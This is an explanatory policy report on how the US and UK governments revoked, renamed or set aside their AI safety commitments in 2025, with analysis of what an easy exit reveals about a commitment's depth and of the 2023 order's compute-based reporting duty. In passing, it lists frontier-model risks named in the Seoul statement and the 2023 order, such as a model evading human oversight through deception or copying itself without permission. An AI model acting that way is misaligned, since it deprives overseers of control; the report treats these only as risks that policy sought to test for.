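# How Governments Dropped and Renamed Their AI Safety Commitments in 2025

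## What governments had promised on AI safety by the end of 2024

Between October 2023 and the end of 2024, the US and UK governments made a series of public commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. Both governments founded institutes to test new AI models and endorsed the declarations of international summits at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul. A new British government also promised a law on AI. Most of these commitments concerned frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time of their release. The governments worried that such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or that its developers might lose control of it.

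In 2025 both governments changed course. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order (the "2023 order") on the day he returned to office. Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, and both declined to sign the declaration of a third summit, in Paris. "Commitment" here means any public undertaking by a government to do or require something for AI safety, whether or not it is legally binding. A commitment's legal form matters because it determines who can undo it and how hard that is.

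### Four forms of promise

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, not a statute. It can announce policy goals and direct officials to pursue them, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. A president can issue one without waiting for Congress to pass a bill or for an agency to write a regulation. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that presidents are generally free to amend, repeal or replace their predecessors' orders, so policies made this way are less likely to survive a change of administration. It gives the example of a rule about telling workers of their right not to join a union. George H. W. Bush ordered it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's order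 in 2009.

When Trump revoked the 2023 order, he left the US AI Safety Institute in place, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

That institute belongs to the second form, a government office with staff, a budget and a task. Its task was largely pre-deployment testing, which means checking a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it. The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and had about 30 employees in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). Congress had not created it by law. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, described it as existing "on a temporary basis" and urged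 Congress to give it permanent authority. Representative Jay Obernolte and others had tried to do that in 2024 through a spending bill. By late February 2025, nobody had introduced the key bills in the new Congress, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could therefore still change the institute's name and mission. Carvao (2025) interpreted his decision to rename it as a shift from long-term risk towards innovation and speed.

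The UK institute had the same weakness. It was part of the government's science and technology department, which funded it. It had no statutory basis, and in July 2024 ministers promised to put it "on a statutory footing". An institute of this sort does have some practical protection, because its specialists are hard to replace, companies are used to dealing with it, and a minister who closed it would lose whatever it could find out.

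A summit declaration, the third form, is a text that governments agree and publish together. US rules distinguish it from a treaty or other international agreement. The parties to an agreement must intend to bind themselves legally, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) excludes documents that carry only "political or moral weight". A president can make such a political commitment alone. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that, for every non-binding instrument in its published reports up to July 2026, the State Department cited no authority except the president's own constitutional power over foreign affairs. Because the Senate does not vote to approve these commitments, no vote is needed to leave them. A government can stop doing what it said it would do, or decline to sign the next text, without announcing either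 decision.

A statute is the hardest of the four to undo. A president cannot repeal one alone, according to the congressional researchers' advice summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* Repeal takes a new act of Congress or, in Britain, of Parliament, where a government with a large majority will usually get its bill through. At the end of 2024 the European Union had a broad statute on AI, but neither Congress nor the UK Parliament had passed one on frontier models.

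### What Bletchley and Seoul asked for

The first AI Safety Summit, held by the UK on 1 and 2 November 2023, produced the Bletchley Declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants, including the United States and China. Getting those two countries to agree on the dangers of AI was probably the document's main achievement. The signatories agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern.

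The governments promised only modest action in response. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and to meet again in 2024. Their joint agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries, which might differ with "national circumstances". The declaration says that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, and encourages them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. No government promised to require any of this. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total, including once in the clause where governments resolve to act on the risks. The declaration sets no deadline except the next meeting, and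 it has no body to check compliance and no clause on withdrawal. It was not binding, though *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, an article in the technology magazine ITPro, called it only "apparently non-binding".

At the same summit, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went somewhat further and agreed with leading AI companies that frontier models should be tested both before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, records that governments would "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in their own capacity for testing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described this agreement, too, as non-binding. The UK also launched its institute at the summit, and set it a first milestone of having an evaluation process ready for the models due out the following year.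 *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, treated the founding of the British and American institutes as the more tangible result of Bletchley.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced three government texts. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. In it, they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and supported creating more safety institutes. An annexed Statement of Intent on safety science expressed a "shared ambition" to link such institutes into a network. It listed steps that governments "may" take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together.

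The third text, a Ministerial Statement of 22 May, had the backing of 27 countries and the EU, but not China. It is the most specific of the Seoul texts. Ministers named two kinds of capability that could create severe risks: giving meaningful help to people seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deception or by a model copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, meaning the levels at which a model's risk would be severe unless someone reduced it. They also stated "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, so a later reader can check whether they did. The statement did not limit what a company may release, and none of the Seoul texts created a legal duty.

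### New priorities in Washington and London

Opposition to the 2023 order began almost as soon as Biden signed it. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump pledged to "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" on his first day (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party adopted the pledge in its July 2024 platform, calling the order "dangerous" and accusing it of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". The party instead offered support for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform did not discuss the order's contents, which were mostly instructions to agencies plus a duty on some developers to report test results.

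On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order. It was one of 78 Biden executive actions that he rescinded within hours of his inauguration, according to *Trump is signing a flurry of executive orders. Here's how those work* (Treisman, 2025). Three days later he signed his own AI order, which required officials to review everything done under the revoked order and suspend whatever did not fit the new aims. Fortune (2025) quoted these aims as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". According to Brookings, the new order targeted actions that stood in the way of America's "global AI dominance". On 27 January, shares in the chip company Nvidia fell 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could match leading American models, apparently at a fraction of the cost. The shock strengthened the case for putting competition with China first, but it does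 not explain the revocation, which Trump had promised more than a year earlier.

The British government's shift was more gradual, and nobody campaigned on it. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. In February 2024, Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had said a Labour government would legally require companies to share test data and to tell the government when they planned a system above a certain level of capability. The new government was vaguer when it set out its programme in the King's Speech of 17 July. It said it would seek to establish "the appropriate legislation" but proposed no specific law, as Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*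 (2024) reported.

Nine days later Kyle addressed both safety and growth in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). He promised the law, a permanent remit for the UK institute and a consultation "shortly". He also commissioned a plan for growth through AI from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur.

The UK government published Clifford's 50 recommendations for growth on 13 January 2025 as its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The first principle listed was "Be on the side of innovators", and Clifford judged the risks of investing and preparing too little to be "much greater" than those of doing too much. But recommendation 23 was to "support and grow" the AI Safety Institute, partly because its work brought Britain influence abroad. Ministers accepted this in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025). They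 also repeated the intention to make the institute a statutory body and said they would consult on a law about the most powerful models, with spring 2025 as the delivery date. The consultation had been promised "shortly" six months earlier and had still not begun. In the foreword, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote of making the country an "AI superpower" and mentioned AI safety once, as a national strength.

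By January 2025, the US government had publicly repudiated its predecessor's AI policy by name, while the British government still held to all its safety promises on paper but had shifted its attention elsewhere.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | The US Commerce Department announces its AI Safety Institute; the UK launches its own; 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration |
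| December 2023 | Trump pledges to cancel the 2023 order |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Governments adopt the Seoul texts |
| July 2024 | The Republican platform promises repeal; the new UK government promises a law on the most powerful models |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US institute |
| 20 November 2024 | The US launches the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco |
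| 13 January 2025 | The UK publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs a new order aimed at AI dominance |
| February 2025 | The US and the UK decline to sign the Paris summit declaration; the UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
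| 29 September 2026 | AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary pledges |
| December 2026 | The US institute, by now under a third name, is testing new models more widely than before |

### The question these reversals raise

The events of early 2025 took a few weeks, and no legislature voted on any of them. Governments could drop their promises this easily partly because of the promises' legal form. One signature could end the 2023 order whether it had changed nothing or had held back every AI company in the country, so the ease of ending it doesn't show how much it had restrained anyone. The wording of the Bletchley and Seoul texts gives some support to the view that the promises never amounted to much. But measuring their effect requires comparing what governments and companies did under the commitments with what they would have done without them.

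## What a cheap exit says about a commitment

A shallow commitment requires little beyond what governments and companies would have done anyway. Nobody can directly observe what they would have done without it, so scholars of international treaties have long argued about what to infer from how states behave. They argued mostly about states that keep their promises, but their arguments also help in judging commitments that governments abandon.

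### Why a clean record can mean little

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states tend to keep their treaties, and that sanctions explain little of this. Governments have limited time for analysis, so officials usually follow an existing rule instead of weighing its disadvantages again. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and sometimes discover those interests while negotiating. Finally, officials feel some obligation to obey the law, and anyone in a ministry who proposes open violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion".

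Chayes and Chayes offered the tendency to comply as a useful working assumption, not as something they had measured. They doubted that anyone could measure it, since it is unclear how a statistician would count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also acknowledged that compliance can fail to solve the problem. The parties to the international whaling convention kept fully to its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

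The best-known reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but denied that this shows much about cooperation. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a rival district that has not cut them. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

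Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to control for difficulty, which they called depth of cooperation and defined as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggested using conditions at signing, or the trend in the years before, to estimate what states would have done, but admitted that both estimates are crude.

A simple model shows why a good compliance record might not mean that a treaty is deep. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100%. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. In Downs and colleagues' example, a 5% cut holds if each country expects two periods of retaliation for cheating, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37%. Where nobody punishes violations, the treaties that exist will mostly be shallow ones with good records.

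Several arms and environmental agreements fit this pattern. SALT, the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the fall in emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which restricts those chemicals. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required far more, and its parties repeatedly broke it. Japan and Italy, for example, each built a cruiser about 20% larger than announced.

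Downs and colleagues discussed awkward cases for this argument, such as the START treaty, which cut nuclear warheads by about 40% with no provision for enforcement. They conceded that such deep agreements exist, but doubted that START was as deep as it looked, because the baseline came from a Soviet political system that had since disappeared. The same problem arises, on a smaller scale, after any change of government, because the old government's conduct is a poor guide to what the new one would have done without the commitment.

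A government could hardly have broken the AI summits' Bletchley Declaration, which repeatedly qualifies its commitments with "as appropriate", so perfect compliance would prove very little. Chayes and Chayes would add that a loose agreement may be the start of "increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". That can be true, but only governments' later conduct can confirm it.

High compliance can also go with real restraint if violators stand to lose enough. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the limits. Regulators then began requiring tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. To interpret what governments or companies did under a commitment,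 we therefore need to know what they would have lost by leaving it.

### A small model of exit

Suppose a government sees a burden *k* and a benefit *b* in keeping a commitment. Dropping the commitment brings an exit burden *x*, made up of legal work, officials' time, damage to the government's reputation and lost votes. The government drops the commitment when *k* − *b* is greater than *x*.

The form of the promise affects *x*. Chayes and Chayes used the example of the treaty limiting ballistic missile defences. Without the treaty, a Soviet defence system would have brought a limited American military or political response. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have damaged every part of the relationship between the two countries. A government that declines to sign the next summit declaration breaks no law and risks much less.

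Set the exit cost at 1, in whatever units the government uses, and consider four commitments.

| Commitment | *k* | *b* | *k* − *b* | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, with no benefit that the government recognises | 2 | 0 | 2 | Drops it |
| Heavy, with a large benefit | 50 | 40 | 10 | Drops it |
| Very light, with no benefit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Keeps it |
| No effect on anyone's conduct, but politically disliked | 3 | 0 | 3 | Drops it |

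An outside observer sees the final column and perhaps has a rough idea of *x*. Three of the four commitments end in the same way, although one restrained the government lightly, one heavily and one not at all. Dropping a commitment that is easy to leave shows only that the government's net burden was above 1, not how much the commitment restrained it.

Keeping a commitment that is easy to drop is more informative, since it shows that the net burden was no more than 1. The restraint could still be large, because a commitment with a burden of 50 and a benefit of 49.5 has a net burden of only 0.5 and would also be kept.

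If the penalty for dropping a commitment were 20 instead, the government would keep all four, and we would learn little from that. But if it dropped one, we could infer that it saw a net burden of more than 20 in keeping it.

The inference is weaker still because *k* and *b* are the burden and benefit as the government sees them, and because both change with whoever holds office. A rule that falls on companies may place almost no burden on a government until the companies complain. The United States sponsored the negotiations on the law of the sea, which ran for more than ten years, and a new administration then found the result unacceptable, although the change of government had not made the text more demanding.

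A US president can easily reverse the "Mexico City policy" on foreign aid, but each reversal changes which organisations can receive federal money. The policy denies federal funding to non-governmental organisations that facilitate or advocate access to abortion. Foster describes in *Persistent unilateral action* how Democratic administrations have rescinded it and Republican ones have reissued it since the Reagan years.

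### How far the odds should move

Probabilities lead to a similar conclusion. Call a commitment idle if it changed nobody's conduct, and restraining if it did. Suppose that an observer starts with even odds between the two. Suppose also that a new government drops a restraining commitment with probability 0.8 and an idle one with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a commitment was restraining, once the government has dropped it:

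(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57

So the exit raises the observer's probability that the commitment was a restraining one from 0.50 to 0.57. If the government had kept the commitment, the probability would have fallen to 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33, a considerably larger change. For the exit to raise it to 0.9, a government would have to be nine times as likely to drop a restraining commitment as an idle one.

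These numbers are invented, and somebody could reasonably reverse them. Governments may drop idle commitments more readily because nobody defends them. If the probability of an exit is 0.8 for an idle commitment and 0.6 for a restraining one, the probability that a dropped commitment was restraining is 0.43, which is still close to even odds.

The reversed numbers reflect the best argument for treating an easy exit as a sign that a commitment was shallow. If the commitment had done much good, the argument goes, it would have won supporters whose anger would have made it hard to leave. That nobody fought the exit suggests that nobody had much to lose.

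This is partly right, but the size of the fight also depends on how well organised the supporters are. Foster argues that weak groups tend to settle for executive action because they can't get a law through Congress. They are still too weak to defend the action later, so it is easily reversed, whatever it did in the meantime. People whom a rule protects from a rare disaster are likely to be weak in this way, since they are numerous, scattered and mostly unaware of the rule.

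A policy can also be ineffective yet hard to drop. *Dismantling public policy* (Bauer, Jordan and colleagues, 2012) includes a chapter by Bernauer and Knill on German waste policy, whose title describes "the dismantling of an ineffective policy" that "becomes increasingly costly". The difficulty of dropping a policy is therefore a poor measure of how much it restrains a government, whether dropping it is easy or hard.

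### Why presidents revoke orders

Research on executive orders helps with the question of whether orders that restrain behaviour are more likely to be revoked. Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) studied every order that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, using survival analysis, a statistical method for working out what makes things last. According to Foster's summary, an order's lifespan depended on the political consequences the issuing president faced, how far that president agreed with Congress, how far the later president agreed with the earlier one, and how strong the order's basis in statute was. None of these factors measures how much the order changed anyone's behaviour.

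Presidents also revoke executive orders fairly often. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on the limits to presidents' unilateral power, reports that presidents later revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21%. George W. Bush revoked twenty-five of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's when he took office in 2017. Thrower writes in *Trump's executive orders can make change* that recent presidents have revoked orders mostly in their first year, and particularly those of political opponents. An order on a contested subject was therefore at risk when the other party took over the presidency, whether or not it had restrained anybody.

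One finding points somewhat the other way. *Between Two Fires* concludes that an opposed or cohesive Congress and high public disapproval make presidents less likely to alter orders, and that these pressures are strongest against large policy changes. A president under such pressure should find it easier to drop a shallow order than a deep one, so a revocation in those conditions would be some evidence that the order was shallow. But in January 2025 Trump had narrow Republican majorities in both houses of Congress, so a revocation then was only weak evidence of this.

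Thrower also found that orders issued while the other party controlled Congress tend to last longer. She argues that presidents moderate such orders to avoid provoking Congress, which leaves their successors less to object to. If so, an order may last because it requires little. Durability, meaning how well a commitment survives a change of government or priorities, is therefore no better than compliance as a measure of restraint.

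Some exits are mainly for display. In their book, Bauer and colleagues describe "dismantling by symbolic action", in which politicians make a show of cutting a policy while leaving most of it in place. Their cases are German waste policy and British water policy. Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear*, similarly suggest that the rhetoric of dismantling may substitute for actual change where many actors can block a cut. This is the fourth row of the table, where the government gains from being seen to leave and so leaves even a commitment that did nothing. Taking the word "safety" out of an institute's name could be a gesture of this kind or could announce a real change in the work, and we can't tell which from the name alone.

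### When everyone expects the exit

The argument so far has considered only the exit itself. The most serious objection is that the prospect of exit weakens a commitment while it is still in force.

If a company spends 10 now on systems that cut the cost of complying with a rule by 4 a year, it takes two and a half years to recover the investment. The company saves 20 and comes out 10 ahead if the rule lasts five years, but saves only 5 and ends up 5 behind if it lasts fifteen months. The 2023 order lasted just under fifteen months, and Trump had already pledged to cancel it by the end of 2023.

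The company may hold back even if it is not certain that the rule will be revoked. Let *p* be the chance that the rule ends after fifteen months, and suppose that otherwise it lasts the full five years. The expected saving is 20 − 15*p*, which exceeds 10 only if *p* is below two-thirds. A company that put the chance of an early end at 70% would do better to comply by hand, do the minimum or wait. If the government then revoked the rule, there would be little to dismantle. An observer would be right to conclude that the rule had restrained little, but the cheap exit would have helped to cause that weak restraint as well as revealing it.

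Officials face a similar choice, because a new programme takes time to build and a successor can end it quickly. Foster cites Turner (2020), who studied how the low durability of executive orders affects what bureaucracies invest in making policy.

This reply is strong for long-lived investments but much weaker for one-off duties. If a company must send the government a test result next month, that costs the same whatever happens in two years. Investment can also go ahead under a policy that is easy to revoke. Under Obama, the Justice Department issued memos telling federal prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal law against cannabis markets that states had legalised. Any later attorney general could withdraw those memos, but the markets grew anyway. The comparison with safety rules is imperfect because the memos gave businesses a chance to make money, while complying with a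 safety rule usually costs them money.

A government that wants people to believe a promise can try to make the promise harder to abandon. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they are serious. They can tie their hands, by ensuring that backing down later would hurt them, for example by angering voters. Or they can sink costs, by spending in advance on something like mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal.

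Fearon was writing about military threats, but his distinction also applies here. Tying hands raises *x*, while sinking costs doesn't necessarily do so. Money spent on founding a testing institute shows that the founders valued it, but a successor who doesn't can ignore what they spent. A summit declaration that any signatory can quietly drop does little to tie hands or sink costs, so companies and other governments had less reason to plan around it.

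Governments may nevertheless deliberately make commitments easy to leave, even when the stakes are very high. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states keep "their exit doors open" because being dragged into the wrong war would be so damaging. He disputes the usual view that states tie their hands to make threats of war believable. If he is right, governments prefer loose commitments even on questions of national survival. A loose AI commitment would then be weak evidence that its makers thought the subject unimportant, though it could still leave companies unsure how long to plan for.

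### Three questions for each case

What a government loses by dropping a commitment isn't enough to determine how much the commitment restrained it. Judging each 2025 case therefore requires asking what the commitment added, what the government lost by dropping it, and what changed afterwards.

Finding out what a commitment added requires comparing conduct under it with conduct before it, and with where the earlier trend was leading. If a company was already testing its models for dangerous abilities, a government's request that it do so may have added nothing. Simmons, reviewing research on treaty violations, points out that states write treaties for specific purposes, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of the purpose behind it. The same problem arises when a government and a company that both already want more testing sign an agreement about it. Statistical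 corrections exist, but Simmons calls them "highly imperfect".

How hard it is to drop a commitment is usually the easiest thing to establish about it, because court cases, votes, delays and diplomatic complaints leave records. This difficulty mainly shows how strong the commitment's legal form and supporters were. It also affects what we can infer from a government's decision to keep or drop a commitment, since either decision means something different when dropping it is easy than when it is hard.

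What changed afterwards is the most informative of the three. Observers can only guess how companies and officials would act without a commitment until the government drops it and they can see what happens. If companies stop testing their models soon after a duty to report the results disappears, and nothing else has changed, the duty was probably why they had kept testing.

When a government drops a safety commitment, other things have often changed too. The government may also be pressing companies to move faster, and so may their competitors. A fall in testing could come from the dropped commitment or from either kind of pressure.

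Conduct that stays the same after a commitment is dropped is harder still to interpret. The simplest explanation is that the commitment had no effect, but people may instead be carrying on out of habit. Chayes and Chayes stressed how readily bureaucracies follow established routines, and a company with a trained testing team may keep using it. The commitment may also have created interests that outlast it. When Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the cannabis memos in January 2018, federal enforcement against the state markets did not visibly resume in the following two years. The memos had still had an effect. Foster's explanation is that they had let an industry grow strong enough to protect itself.

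Another rule may also replace a dropped commitment. *Policy dismantling and its ripple effects on local policy-making* (Policy & Politics, 2025) describes research on a national childcare policy whose end led local governments to start their own programmes. The researchers warn that these programmes remain fragile because local budgets are small and local politicians change. For an AI company, the replacement could be European law, a customer's contract or its own promise.

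Records of testing from before a commitment can help distinguish these explanations. If the commitment had no effect, testing should be about the same before, during and after it. If testing rose when the commitment began and stayed high after it ended, habit or a substitute rule is more likely. Habit should weaken as staff leave and be absent from companies founded later. A substitute rule has a written scope, so testing should continue at the companies it covers and decline at the rest.

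## The revocation of the US executive order on AI

The 2023 order filled 36 pages of the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official gazette, and nearly all of it directed federal officials. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* counts 150 requirements for agencies and other federal bodies. Only one provision, Section 4.2, demanded much of the companies that build frontier models. It directed the Commerce Secretary to require them to report on their training plans, security and safety test results.

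Trump revoked the whole order, which ended the reporting duty, but agencies had already finished much of their work under it. A White House memo on agencies' own use of AI stayed in force until April 2025, when a new memo replaced it and kept most of its rules.

### The tasks for agencies

Most of the tasks in the order's chapter on safety and security were studies, guidelines and pilot projects, with deadlines of 90 to 270 days. NIST, the standards agency, had to write guidance on generative AI and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The Energy Department had to build tools to check whether a model could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Defense and Homeland Security departments each had to try using AI to find weaknesses in government software, and the Treasury had to publish a report on cybersecurity at banks.

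Some of the order's tasks were meant to continue. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as power grids, had to assess its exposure to AI risks within 90 days and at least once a year after that. The White House science office had to write a framework to encourage companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. That requirement would have changed laboratory practice, because suppliers that didn't screen would have lost federally funded customers.

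### How the reporting duty worked

Section 4.2 applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

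The company had to describe any training under way or planned, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers. It had to say who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy. It also had to report the results of red-team tests. Until NIST published its guidance, these had to include the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

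Section 4.2 did not require companies to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model. A company that had not tested its model for biological weapons risks could truthfully report that it had no results.

The order used computing power to decide who had to report. Developers had to report if training a model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who owned or built a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and capacity. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision commonly used for training. A cluster of that size would need about twelve days at its theoretical top speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, and in practice perhaps a month.

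The legal authority for safety reporting came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from companies to study the industries that support national defence. The Commerce Department therefore had to present the reporting as a matter of military supply. In its proposed rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI, that accidents with unreliable models could kill people, and that the government needed to know which models were secure enough to buy. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which was to collect the reports, also cited misuse by foreign adversaries. This reasoning is coherent, but opponents of the order could fairly argue that it stretched a law written for factories.

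The department began by sending a mandatory one-off survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Defense Production Act makes the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies disclosed or whether any official acted on it.

In September 2024 the department proposed to turn the survey into a routine:

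1. A company planning a training run or a cluster above the thresholds within the next six months would say so by email on the next quarterly date: 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October.
2. The bureau would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up question.
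4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this every quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

The proposal kept the 10²⁶ threshold. Its definition of a cluster no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre, but it required faster connections between them. The department left biological models for a separate survey.

The department's estimates of the reporting burden were low. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly a sixth of one employee's working year. For five companies, it would be about half a working year each. The department also wrote that the training threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

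The estimate would have to be about a hundred times too low before a company spending billions of dollars on computing noticed the cost. It may be too low, since an agency has reason to be optimistic about the burden of its own rule. It also counts only hours of paperwork, and what a company might fear most is a leak of its plans.

### The revocation and the case for it

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148, which is mostly a list of Biden's actions. The 2023 order is item (ggg), the 59th of 78, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. In the preamble to Order 14148, Trump criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but gives no reason for revoking an order on AI.

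The White House explained the revocation three days later, when it issued Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order required a review of everything done under the old order and a new AI action plan within 180 days, and gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memos on agencies' use and purchase of AI. In a fact sheet published the same day, the White House called the 2023 order's control over AI development onerous and unnecessary. It argued that the burdens on companies would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership, but did not estimate their cost.

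This is hard to defend as a description of what companies faced in January 2025, when they had answered one survey and the quarterly rule was still a draft. The better argument is that the duty could have expanded. The bureau's questions were not limited to the topics in the draft, and the Commerce Secretary could have lowered the thresholds without asking Congress. Officials who receive regular reports of dangerous test results may also come under pressure to act on them, which could turn a reporting system into a licensing system. Opponents of licensing therefore had a reason to end the reports while doing so was still easy.

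Defenders of the order replied that revoking it achieved little because agencies had already done most of the work. That may be true of the order's 150 requirements, but the reporting duty was unfinished.

### What became of the rule

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the Commerce Department did not issue a final rule in the 101 days before the revocation. frtracker.app, a site that follows federal rulemaking, still listed the rule as a proposal in February 2026. Trackers can lag behind agencies, but the department appears to have published neither a final version nor a formal withdrawal.

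Because the rule was not final, revoking the order was enough to end the duty, and that took one line in a list of 78 revocations. A final rule would have stayed in the federal regulations until the department issued another rule to remove it or Congress cancelled it. Congress would have been quicker, since a statute lets it cancel recently issued rules by simple majority and Republicans held both houses. Either route would have required somebody to defend the repeal of this particular duty.

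When Trump revoked the order, he removed the instruction to collect information under the Defense Production Act but did not change the Act. A later Commerce Secretary would therefore not have needed a new law on AI to send the survey again.

### Whether the duty was about to bind

A reporting threshold that no model has crossed restrains nobody. To judge what Trump dropped, it is therefore important to know when models would have crossed 10²⁶ operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates training compute from whatever companies disclose, and where they disclose too little, from a model's test scores. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ operations, which dates from around the middle of 2025, and a later summary by Epoch AI give these figures:

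| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.38 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 1.5 |
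| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 |

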